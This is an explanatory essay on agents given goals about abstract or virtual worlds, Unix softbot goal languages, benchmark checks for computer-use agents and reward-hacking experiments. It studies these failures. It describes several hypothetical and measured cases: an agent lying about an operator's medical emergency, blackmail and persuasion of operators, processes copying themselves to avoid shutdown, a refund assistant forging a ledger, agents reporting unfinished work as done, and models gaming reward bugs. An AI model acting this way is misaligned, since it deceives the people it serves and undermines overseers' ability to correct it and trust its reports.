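An agent with any of the goals described so far has a stake in the physical world. Some researchers have proposed removing that stake by giving the agent a goal about a mathematical object, such as the text that a certain program returns. Rewriting a scorer's file or taking over a server can't change a mathematical fact, so the agent would have no reason to do either. It would not pay Ana, but people could study its answers and decide what to do with them.

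### A world with nothing outside it

An early version appeared in *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 thread on the forum LessWrong where people proposed goals for a superhuman AI and others explained how each would go wrong. The contributor cousin_it suggested building an AI inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. The AI would be certain that nothing exists outside the grid, and its goal would be to write the answer to a formal question at a chosen spot in it. People would run the grid for many steps, stop it and read the answer.

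In *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, cousin_it describes how such an AI could act. A pattern of cells in a grid works as a computer and contains a description of the grid, including itself. It searches for a proof that some output would produce its goal state. That output then controls two "guns" that build things by firing small moving patterns at each other. The computer has no separate drive to survive, so if its goal is an empty grid, it looks for an output that destroys everything, including itself.

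Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested a medical use in *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!* (2015). The AI gets an extremely detailed model of a sealed room that contains a person with advanced cancer, supplies for a month, programmable surgical tools and equipment for mixing chemicals. Its goal is to send the room commands that leave this simulated person "alive and not having cancer". Armstrong expects the AI to exploit some gap in the definition of those words at first and kill the simulated patient. People would tighten the definition and run the model again until the treatment looked right, then try to adapt it for real patients.

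Under virtual realism, connecting an agent to a real shop seems dangerous if the agent's goals are entirely about digital things. Armstrong deliberately designs such an agent but never connects it to one. He also warns against letting an AI act in the real world on the grounds that it behaved well when tested in a virtual one.

### Refusing outside help

People might offer a virtual AI a faster computer, or alter its virtual world to make the task easier. Armstrong wanted it to turn down both offers, and *How the virtual AI controls itself* (2015) sets out a design with these parts:

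- *V* is a virtual world that accepts a single string of text, *O*, as input.
- *u* is a utility function defined on *V*.
- *T* is a threshold for *u*, so that the AI can stop at a good enough answer.
- *P* is a complete specification of an algorithm, including the virtual machine it runs on and the amount of memory it has.

Let *E(u | O)* be the expected utility in *V* when the input is *O*, and let ∅ be the empty string. Armstrong's statement *r(P, O, V, T)* is true if *P* outputs *O* when run on *V*, and either *O* = ∅ or *E(u | O)* > *T*.

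A program *Q(V, P, T)* looks for a non-empty string *O* that makes this statement true. It returns *O* if it finds one and ∅ otherwise. Armstrong's proposed AI is *Q(V, Q, T)*, with *Q* in place of *P*. It succeeds only if *Q* itself, with exactly the memory in its specification, returns a string that works in the original *V*.

Suppose *V* is a simulated shop, *O* is a set of refund rules, *u* is the share of simulated customers who get their money back, and *T* is 0.95. With one gigabyte of memory, *Q* finds rules that score 0.96. Someone offers it ten gigabytes, enough to find rules that score 0.99. But *Q* as specified does not return those better rules, so the statement *r* is false for them and they don't count as a success. Speeding up the simulated bank doesn't help, because *u* is defined on the shop before that change.

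Armstrong also suggests that *Q* begin by proving that any good string it finds will make *r* true. A program with extra memory is no longer *Q*, so it can't rely on that proof. Armstrong says the AI seems to reject small offers of extra resources but to be indifferent to large ones. Presumably a slightly larger program loses the proof and gains little, while a much larger one can simulate *Q* and see what it would return. An indifferent AI might still accept an offer, and the design doesn't include a step where *Q* considers one. Armstrong leaves the search and the calculation of *E* to "magic-super-intelligence-stuff".

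By March 2016 Armstrong had rejected a related idea, which he describes in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*. He had imagined an AI that looks for the best action "machine A" could compute and knows that it is machine A. It would avoid modifying itself, since it would then stop being machine A. But for the same reason it would try to stop other people from modifying it, so it would have a preference about the real world.

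His replacement allows for interference. The AI considers one hypothesis, *H₁*, that its model of the virtual machine is exactly right, and another, *H₂*, that random bits sometimes flip. From outside, a flipped bit means that something in the real world has disturbed the program. The AI can press a button that shuts down the virtual world, and it maximizes

*u\* = d^t · [(u | H₁) + (2 | H₂)]*,

where *u* is between 0 and 1, *t* is the step at which it presses the button, and *d* is slightly less than 1, so waiting has a cost. The AI therefore finishes its task and shuts down, or shuts down early if it suspects interference enough.

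How suspicious the AI must be before it stops depends on how much work remains. Let *p* be the probability of *H₂*, let *d* be 0.99, and suppose the AI needs 50 more steps to raise *u* from 0 to 1. Pressing the button now is worth *2p*, and finishing first is worth about *0.605 · (1 + p)*, so the AI stops at once if *p* is above about 0.43. With only ten steps left, the threshold rises to about 0.83. An AI that had almost finished would continue despite strong evidence of interference. Armstrong says the formula could probably be improved.

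### The program and the process

*Q* is an abstract program whose output follows from its specification, just as 91 follows from 7 × 13. A process running *Q* on a particular computer is a physical thing that people can stop, move or damage.

| Event | What the program returns | The process on this computer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone unplugs the computer | No change | Stops |
| The process copies itself to another server | No change | Is more likely to have a surviving copy |
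| Someone adds memory | No change, since a program with more memory is a different program | May find an answer sooner |
| A fault overwrites the result | No change | Leaves a wrong answer in memory |

Quila's essay *Platonism* uses this difference as a rule for choosing goals. Quila accepts the goal "in isolation from any world, (try to) output A", where *A* might be a proof or the true answer to a question, but rejects the goal of getting *A* stored in the memory of the physical computer running the agent. If an agent with that second goal can't work out *A*, it has a reason to acquire more resources.

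Suppose a process searching for a proof has a 0.6 chance of finishing before a planned shutdown, or 0.9 if it first copies itself to another server. If its goal is to have the proof in memory, copying itself raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.9. If its goal is for the program to return a proof, and it assigns that a probability of 0.7, the expected value is 0.7 whether or not it copies itself.

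One proposal in *The Friendly AI Game* was an oracle whose only goal is to give correct answers to yes-or-no questions. Another contributor imagined it turning the solar system into a computer to answer a single question. This would happen even if the questions were about pure mathematics, because giving an answer is a physical event and more hardware makes a correct answer more likely.

An agent can "try" to be a program with a certain output even though its program is already fixed, an idea Quila notes people find odd. The steps that determine the output include the agent's own reasoning, so the agent has an incentive to reason well. It has no incentive to protect the machine or leave it alone, so an agent with an abstract goal might damage a server by accident and not care.

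*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) objects to treating software as if it had behavior of its own, because the hardware that "interprets" it determines what it does. Armstrong's *P* partly meets this objection by including the virtual machine in its specification. But a physical computer must still run that virtual machine, and only the physical computer can produce an answer that anyone reads.

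In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) asks whether people can describe an algorithm purely by its internal operations or must also mention its purpose in the world. The internal description could be enough to specify the agent's goal. The shop also needs to know the purpose, since the same operations might calculate refunds or moves in a game.

### The boxed myopic agent

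Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to get a similar indifference to the outside world from an agent that does seek reward. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI is myopic, which means it maximizes only the reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to leave the room, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. Any effect BoMAI has on the outside world therefore comes too late to increase that episode's reward.

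A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and the probability of this rises with how much BoMAI expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability shrinks towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that the models BoMAI considers include the true description of the world, so BoMAI has to consider far more models than any real computer could.

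The room alone doesn't make BoMAI safe. Like the agent with the magic box and the camera, it might adopt a proximal hypothesis, in this case that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory and not the number the operator enters. It could then gain by persuading the operator to leave and start something that changes the stored number after the episode ends, since that number would still be a physical record that someone could edit.

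To discourage this belief, Cohen and colleagues penalize models that use a lot of memory during an episode. A model that uses *ℓ* memory cells to predict the episode's rewards starts with a weight proportional to *β^ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.1, three extra cells reduce a model's weight a thousandfold. Memory used between episodes isn't penalized, so an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is closed and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

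Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. Under their theorem, as *β* approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onward, always plan with a benign model. The theorem doesn't specify when that episode comes. They argue informally that BoMAI would be safe earlier too, because it would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

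The theorem depends on the "Space Requirements Assumption", which is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks and found the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. The networks' widths ranged from 8 units for a pendulum described by three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. Another walking task with 24 variables needed a width of only 400, so the width doesn't depend only on the size of the environment. The tasks are also separate from one another, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus the world around it. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter.

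The proposed room is far stricter than a software sandbox. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around each inner box, and types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous for the operator than coal mining. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion about BoMAI and still calls it impractical.

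### Whether a virtual world can be useful

If an AI knows nothing about the real world, it can't answer most of the questions people care about. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a critic gave the example of translating a book from English into Finnish well enough for a native speaker. cousin_it's sandbox would suit mathematical questions, but the critics doubted it was better than an ordinary theorem prover.

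Armstrong replies that many models are already detailed enough for some tasks. An AI could search a library of molecules for ones that bind to a particular site on a protein. Some would bind only in the model, but Armstrong expects people who tested its top 1,000 suggestions would either find a real drug or learn that their model was badly wrong. The approach would also expose flaws in economic or biological models, because the AI would exploit them.

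As a virtual world becomes more useful, it becomes more like the real one. For the cancer example, Armstrong assumes a near-perfect simulation of a human being. A reader pointed out that if the simulated patient were conscious, the room would be a torture chamber. Armstrong admitted that he hadn't thought of this. He suggested looking for safer examples, but also argued that deliberate torture was unlikely and that some people might volunteer if it led to a cure. He says that how well the method works with a cruder model is an unsolved problem.

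A simulated shop would be a more modest case, because testing refund rules against mistyped account numbers doesn't require simulating a brain. But if the simulation left out customers who spend their refunds only after paying rent, the AI would have no reason to choose rules that help them.

### Answers that leave the room

An agent with no interest in the physical world can still change it, because people read the agent's output and act on it. Armstrong imagines asking an AI with a model of biology and epidemics to cure the flu. It designs a virus that makes people almost immune, and the early tests succeed. A few years later the virus kills everyone, which eliminates the flu. The AI was not trying to deceive anyone, but its goal did not include keeping people alive. Armstrong proposes checking every way in which a solution works, including whether people in the model die.

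BoMAI has a reason to influence its operator, because the operator supplies its reward. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai asks what BoMAI would say to an operator who described symptoms and asked whether they needed emergency treatment. If the true answer were yes, BoMAI would say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the reward would stop. Cohen accepts this and says that BoMAI can do only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving. Reporting whether Ana's transfer has arrived is not such a task, because nobody in the room could check the answer.

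Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects more broadly that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a person rather than ones that are good. Cohen proposes asking for a plan in one episode and the best argument against it in the next, so that the operators become better judges. Wei Dai replies that BoMAI would also optimize the criticism to sound convincing, so the operators would need a criticism of the criticism, and the number of possible exchanges would grow exponentially.

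Wei Dai also worries that BoMAI might persuade its operator of a worldview that calls for generosity toward the AI, and that the operator might later spread it. Cohen thinks this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because BoMAI would choose its words for their effect on its current reward, not on the outside world. Cohen would also fix such problems as they arose and try again. Wei Dai points out that each new attempt is another chance for BoMAI to find a catastrophic form of persuasion. If every redesign carried an independent 2 percent risk, the total risk over twenty redesigns would be about one in three.

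More directly, BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing in the outside world after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat and knows which actions would carry it out.

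### When the players are part of the game

A reader of Armstrong's cancer post argued that an AI's goal includes reality as long as reality can affect the virtual world. Suppose an AI's only goal is to win an online shooting game. Although the victory would be entirely virtual, the best way to win could be to look up its opponents' real identities, break into their accounts and distract them with embarrassing childhood photographs.

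Another reader replied that Armstrong's AI is different because its designers give it a fixed model and it never tries to infer another. To such an AI, the sealed room is just a very large mathematical problem, like finding a path through a maze. This reply works for a closed world such as *V*, where the starting state and the AI's one input determine the whole future, but not for a game with live players or a shop that receives real orders. To do well in those cases, the AI has to model whoever supplies the next input.

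Even a closed world runs on hardware that can fail. In *The Friendly AI Game*, someone suggested that a cosmic ray might flip a cell and lead the AI to discover the world outside. The proposed fix was to compute each cell several times and halt if the results disagreed. Without such a check, an AI that is completely certain of one deterministic world can't interpret the flipped cell, because every hypothesis it considers gives the event a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Armstrong's *H₂* gives the AI a hypothesis under which the event is possible.

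### Getting the agent to have the goal

In all these thought experiments, the designer stipulates what the agent cares about, which developers who train a neural network can't do. During training, the program's correct output and the contents of this computer's memory would almost always match, so reward would reinforce a goal about either one. Quila's essay covers which goal to choose and leaves for later how training could produce it. Even an agent with the intended goal about *V* could be wrong about what belongs to *V*. Some models have already mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

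Thought experiments can reveal flaws in a design without anyone building it, as they did with machine A, which would defend itself. Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence about a design than finding one. An early draft of the BoMAI paper penalized slow models, and Christiano noticed that a model could avoid most of the penalty by storing its predictions in a table beforehand. In response, Cohen changed how the draft weighted models, and later replaced that scheme with the penalty on memory. Cohen also writes that it took months to notice the hypothesis about the stored reward.

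The thought experiments suggest testing whether a trained agent will give up something that counts toward its goal, such as a correct answer on another problem, to get more memory. An agent that cared only about what its abstract program returns would have no reason to make this trade. Simply offering more memory would reveal little, because such an agent might accept it out of indifference.

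## Built systems: goals written as checks on the state of a computer

Engineers who build an agent, unlike the designer in a thought experiment, have to write its goal as something a program can check, usually a condition on files, settings or database rows. Planning researchers did this for Unix agents in the early 1990s, and people who write tests for computer-use agents do it today.

### The Unix softbots

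The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI research should be based on mobile robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments, and proposed using operating systems and databases instead. Programs cost less to build and experiment with than robots. They also let researchers avoid physical problems that Etzioni considered difficult but peripheral, such as noisy sensors.

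Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built a "softbot", or software robot, called Rodney. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal) describes its effectors as commands that change the system, such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file. Its sensors are commands that return information, such as `ls`, which lists a directory. A user could tell Rodney to keep every file in a shared directory readable by a group, or to compress large, unused files at midnight.

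Etzioni's case is strong for goals like these. A user who wants a file to be readable wants its permission setting changed, and Rodney can inspect that setting. The case is weaker when a goal extends beyond the machine. Rodney's print action sends a file to the user's preferred printer and displays "Print job completed" when the job's status changes. Rodney can't check whether the pages are legible or whether a colleague has taken them.

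In *Software agents are a testbed for other realms in Core AI*, Coen (1994) accepted Etzioni's conclusion but not his arguments for it. Coen, who was developing the SodaBots system, pointed out that softbots worked with low-level Unix commands and didn't seem to interact with anyone except their owners.

The Internet Softbot, which grew out of the same project, had some goals that involved other people. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) give the example request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The softbot looks up everyone called Mitchell at the university and, if there are several, asks the user to choose one. It then translates the request into a logical goal requiring every budget memo without the word "draft" to be `delivered.to` this Mitchell.

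That condition names a person, but the planner's only information about each command is what its programmers wrote. When a command succeeded, Rodney's planner recorded the effects they had listed for it. If the Internet Softbot treated email the same way, a memo counted as delivered once the mail command had run, whether or not Mitchell ever saw it.

### Finding out and making true

A planner works backward from a goal to actions that would make it true, which can go wrong when the goal is to find something. Suppose a user wants to delete a file called `core-dump`, so the planner first needs to find a file with that name. It could meet that goal by renaming `paper.tex` to `core-dump`, and then delete the user's paper. Etzioni and colleagues use this example to explain a distinction in UWL, the language Rodney's goals are written in.

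In UWL, a statement can be true, false or unknown. The language separates a command's effects on the world from its effects on what the planner knows, and a label on each goal shows which effects the planner may use to achieve it.

| Label | What the planner may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfy` | Use any means, including changing the world | Make this file readable |
| `find-out` | Learn whether the condition holds, without changing it | Find the file called `core-dump` |
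| `hands-off` | Nothing that changes the condition | Don't delete any files |

With the `find-out` label, renaming the paper no longer counts as achieving the goal. But the label also forbids changing the name, which is awkward if the user wants the softbot to find `paper.tex` and rename it `kr.tex`. A later language, SADL, solved this with a label called `initially`, which Golden and Weld (1996) introduced in *Representing Sensing Actions*. With this label, the planner must find out whether a condition was true when the user gave the goal. Renaming another file can't help with that, and once the planner has the answer, it is free to change the name.

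Golden's *Leap Before You Look* gives a similar example, in which a planner has to find a file called `aips.tex`. Listing the directory `/papers` reveals where the file is only if it is in `/papers`. A planner could guarantee this by moving the file there first, but that "misses the point if the goal is to find" it. Golden's planner can instead assume the file is there and list the directory to test that assumption. The test has to be an observation, because making the assumption true afterwards would not show whether it was true before.

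A program can also meet a goal by doing too much. In Golden's *Acting on information* (1999), a user wants a block list of everyone who has sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. If the goal requires only that these senders be on the list, the softbot can achieve it by listing everyone who has ever written to the user. Golden therefore adds a stricter form of goal that requires the list to contain those senders and nobody else.

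To apply a condition like "nobody else" or "every file", the planner needs complete information about the people or files the condition covers. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner that records where its information is complete. After running `ls -a /tex`, it knows every file in that directory and can conclude that an unlisted file isn't there, but files elsewhere remain unknown. By the same reasoning, a full listing of the refunds table could show that Ana's refund isn't in the table, but not that she hasn't been paid. The planner assumes that its information is correct and that nothing else changes the system. The softbot relaxed these assumptions by giving its beliefs expiry times.

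None of these labels quite fits Ana's refund. The shop wants the assistant to change the refund's status by paying Ana, not by editing the row. A `satisfy` goal about the status allows either method, while `find-out` and `hands-off` rule out both, because paying Ana also changes the status.

The softbots had some protection against this problem because they could plan only with commands that someone had described to them. Rodney had descriptions of just over forty commands. If nobody had described a command for editing the refunds table, no plan could have included one. A computer-use agent with a shell is not limited to a short list of commands.

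### The First Law of Robotics

A softbot can achieve what its user asked for and still cause damage. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a user who tells a softbot to reduce disk use below 90 percent, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni try to express part of this law as conditions that a planner can check.

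Their main condition is `dont-disturb(C)`. Let *W₀* be the state of the world when the user gives the order, and *Wⱼ* the state after the *j*th action. A plan satisfies the condition if, for everything that *C* might apply to,

*if C is true in W₀, then C is true in every Wⱼ*.

For the disk, *C* is "*f* is on tape or *f* is still a file". Before adding the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the paper, the planner checks whether the deletion would make *C* false. If the paper has no copy on tape, it would, so the planner must back up the paper first or find another plan. If no safe plan exists, it refuses the order.

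A weaker condition, `restore(C)`, requires *C* to be true again at the end. For example, a softbot that uncompresses old mail to search it should compress it again afterwards. An order from the user overrides a `restore` condition but not a `dont-disturb` condition.

Both conditions protect only what was true at the start. If one of a user's private files is already readable by everyone, the softbot doesn't have to protect it. This has the advantage that no set of `dont-disturb` conditions can be contradictory, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But an assistant can also satisfy them all without paying Ana the forty euros, because she didn't have the money at the start.

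Weld and Etzioni make only tentative suggestions about the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. A softbot could try to stop people from harming themselves, but Weld and Etzioni expect users to find this "extremely annoying", and the softbot might spend all its time looking for dangers. Their conditions also can't limit how much of a resource a plan uses. To use as little of the resource as possible, a planner might have to examine every plan that achieves the goal.

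A `dont-disturb` condition could in principle stop the assistant from forging the ledger. Let *C* be "the ledger doesn't mark this customer as refunded, or the customer has the money". Ana is unmarked at the start, so *C* is true, and marking her as refunded without paying her would make it false. But `dont-disturb` applies after every action, so it also forbids the ordinary practice of entering a refund before the money arrives. A `restore` condition would allow the delay, but the planner abandons any `restore` condition it can't achieve.

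With either condition, the planner needs to know whether Ana has the money. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent starts with complete and correct information, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Under those assumptions, the planner's database records whether Ana has the money, as it does any other fact. They acknowledge that relaxing the assumptions is an open problem, and in their article on the Internet Softbot they describe the safety ideas as preliminary and not yet implemented.

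### An OSWorld task

Rodney's planner searched for actions that would make a written condition true, so anyone could read its goal. In today's benchmarks for computer-use agents, only the scorer uses a written condition. The agent gets an instruction in ordinary language, and whatever goal it forms is somewhere in a trained network.

OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) is a set of 369 tasks that agents perform on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. One task asks the agent to clean up the computer by removing any tracking data that Amazon has saved. The test harness resets the machine to a fixed state before each attempt, and the agent then looks at the screen, clicks and types until it decides it has finished. A short program called a getter reads the browser's cookies, the small records that websites store there. Another program, called a metric, gives a score of 1 if no cookies from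 amazon.com remain and 0 otherwise.

In the check, "tracking data" means cookies, which is reasonable, although websites can store data in other ways. The check also passes an agent that deletes every cookie in the browser and so logs the user out of other sites. This is the same mistake as Golden's overlong block list. A `hands-off` condition on the other cookies would fix it, but someone would have to think to add it.

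When OSWorld launched, the best model passed about 12 percent of the tasks and people passed about 72 percent. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported in August that an agent called Sai had scored 73 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 62.57 percent. Cross takes Sai's score to mean that roughly three-quarters of "defined operational tasks" could be done without human intervention. That conclusion holds only if the checks are accurate and a company's tasks resemble those in the benchmark.

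The best agents score 98 percent on a set of 52 shorter office tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). Most of their errors come from misreading values on the screen, and the agents usually report the work as done anyway. The scorer therefore catches errors that a user relying on the agent's report would miss.

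Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is compatible with a near-perfect score on scripted checks, because the tasks and standards differ, but it suggests caution about treating such a score as evidence that an employer would accept the work.

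### Audits of the checks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides designers of such tests with a checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the agent has succeeded.

An agent can pass some *τ-bench* tasks without doing anything. Some of the simulated airline customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. When the researchers behind the checklist tested an agent that does nothing, it passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. The check correctly verified the database, but a pass did not show that the agent had understood the policy or even read the customer's message.

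Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error. They examined the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots from 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | What its checks examine | Failed runs audited | Correct work scored as failure | Broken tasks |
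|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers, compared with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong, or 15.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0 percent). Another five runs lacked enough evidence for a judgement. In one WebArena task, the check rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery information. On AssistantBench, one agent looking for a restaurant met a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out.

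WorkArena's checks also read specific fields in business records, so its result is encouraging for a shop that wants to check a refunds table. But the result comes from only 24 runs, and a sample that small would contain no errors about 29 percent of the time even if 5 percent of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong.

Among the 122 genuine failures, mistakes in planning and checking results were more common than mistakes in carrying out actions. An agent might stop too early or keep repeating a click that has no effect. All of these mistakes lead to the same final score of 0.

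Dong and colleagues audited only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures, so they could not measure how often bad work passes. For Ana, bad work passing is the more serious error, because nobody has a reason to look into her missing refund until she complains. If a check wrongly fails her refund, someone will probably look into it and find that she has her money.

### Three checks for Ana's refund

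The shop could write a check for Ana's refund at three strengths:

1. The record check passes if the refunds table has a row for Ana's order with the status "processed".
2. The history check passes if the assistant's run added exactly one such row, for forty euros, and changed no other customer's row. The payment company's log must also show one matching payment, and not store credit.
3. The receipt check passes if the history check passes, the payment hasn't bounced after 45 days, and Ana answers yes when the scorer asks whether the money arrived.

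*EnvOS* (2026) uses something close to the history check for insurance-style claims, where a limit can change while the agent is working. A 108-line script compares saved copies of the database with the access log. It tests whether the agent approved exactly one payment after the change, and whether the amount was correct under the limit that applied at that moment. It doesn't test delivery. The researchers also tested their main checking tools on prepared cases with sealed answers. The tools gave the expected verdict in 24 of 28 cases, so even a careful check can have bugs.

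The next table applies the three refund checks to seven situations.

| What happens | Correct refund? | Record check | History check | Receipt check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant edits the row and pays nothing | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The assistant pays Ana twice | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The assistant gives Ana store credit | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ana's bank returns the transfer a week later | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
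| At Ana's request, the shop pays her from another account | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ana gets the money but never answers | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The money goes to a thief, who answers from Ana's email account | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The record check passes all seven cases, including five that it should fail. The history check and the receipt check each give the wrong verdict in three cases, though not the same three. The receipt check correctly fails the returned transfer but also fails a good refund because Ana didn't reply. The payment from another account resembles the correct work that OSWorld's checks rejected, since the assistant reached the right outcome by a route nobody had anticipated.

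These counts don't show which check would make the fewest errors in practice, because some of the situations are much rarer than others. The history check works only if the assistant can't write to the payment company's log.

A developer who needs thousands of scored runs can't wait 45 days for each, and a simulated shop has no real customer who can confirm that the money arrived. Simulating a bank that sometimes returns transfers would make the test more realistic, but the test would then check "Ana has the money" against a row in the simulated bank's database. The receipt check is therefore mostly useful for auditing a sample of live refunds.

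### What a pass proves

Like any other reading, a pass doesn't guarantee that Ana has her money. How likely she is to have it depends on how often refunds that pass later bounce. Suppose that out of 100 refunds, 90 reach the customer, 4 bounce after a week and 6 fail immediately. If the scorer runs the history check on the day of the refund, 94 pass, including the 4 that will bounce, so a customer whose refund passes has about a 96 percent chance of keeping the money.

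Passing the record check can mislead the shop about the assistant's goal. In the earlier example, an assistant that did the task had a 0.9 chance of producing a "paid" record, while one that edited the record was certain to produce it. Suppose the shop initially considers the two equally likely. After one pass, the probability that it has the editing assistant rises to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent. After ten passes in a row, it is about 74 percent, so a perfect score is evidence that the assistant has the wrong goal.

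The history check rules out an assistant that only edits records, but not one that tries to pay Ana and edits the record only when the payment fails. That assistant gets the same scores as one that cares whether Ana is paid, because both pass when the payment goes through and fail when it doesn't. The shop can tell them apart only by looking at what they did in the failed runs.

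## Controlled experiments: agents that can reach their own tests, rewards and sensors

Researchers can cause such failed runs on purpose. They make a task hard, leave a test file, an answer or a sensor within an agent's reach, and compare what the agent does under different conditions.

Suppose the refund assistant marks Ana's row as "processed" after her payment fails. It may have a goal about the score that the row earns. It may have a habit of editing rows because training once rewarded this, and keep doing it even when it gains nothing. Or it may believe that the shop wants the row changed, perhaps because a colleague is paying Ana by hand. Changing the conditions can help separate these explanations. An assistant with a goal about the score should stop if the edit no longer affects the score, and one that misunderstood the shop should stop if the shop forbids the edit. An assistant acting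 from habit might continue in both cases. The result of a ban is harder to interpret, because an assistant that cares about its score may also obey if it expects a penalty.

### Tomatoes, blocks and a reward file

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid where an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a second score, hidden from the agent, counts those that really are. One tile holds a bucket, a simple version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which the agent can put over its head to make all the tomatoes look watered.

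Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on this grid and several others. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did badly on the hidden score in the grids where the two differed. The researchers expected this, since the agents had no information to distinguish the bucket from a sprinkler that really watered the tomatoes. The result agrees with the theory of observation-based rewards, but these agents had no concept of a tomato.

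In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the grids. In the tomato-watering grid, GPT-5-mini got an average visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with use of the bucket. However, an agent could get a visible reward of about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from exploiting the bucket fully. The prompts left out the goal and the reward, so the models weren't told that anyone wanted the tomatoes watered.

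Another grid gives clearer evidence about habits. A boat is supposed to circle a track, but it can earn the same reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. Small Qwen models showed no gap between visible and hidden scores before training. After reinforcement learning, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. They found the back-and-forth trick at once, and training reinforced it. They never tried a full lap, so they had not chosen the trick by comparing the scores of the two routes. In a separate test without training, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22, so part of its earlier failure came from not knowing the task.

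*REALab* (2020) sets the problem in a three-dimensional simulation that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading. The simulated physics makes this tampering possible without a specially programmed "tamper" action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* tested its method of rating independently chosen actions on this platform, and reports that it worked in complex tasks where tampering was possible. *REALab* acknowledges that the blocks are less involved in its tasks than human supervisors are in real work, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation. An agent that leaves the blocks alone might therefore still influence a supervisor.

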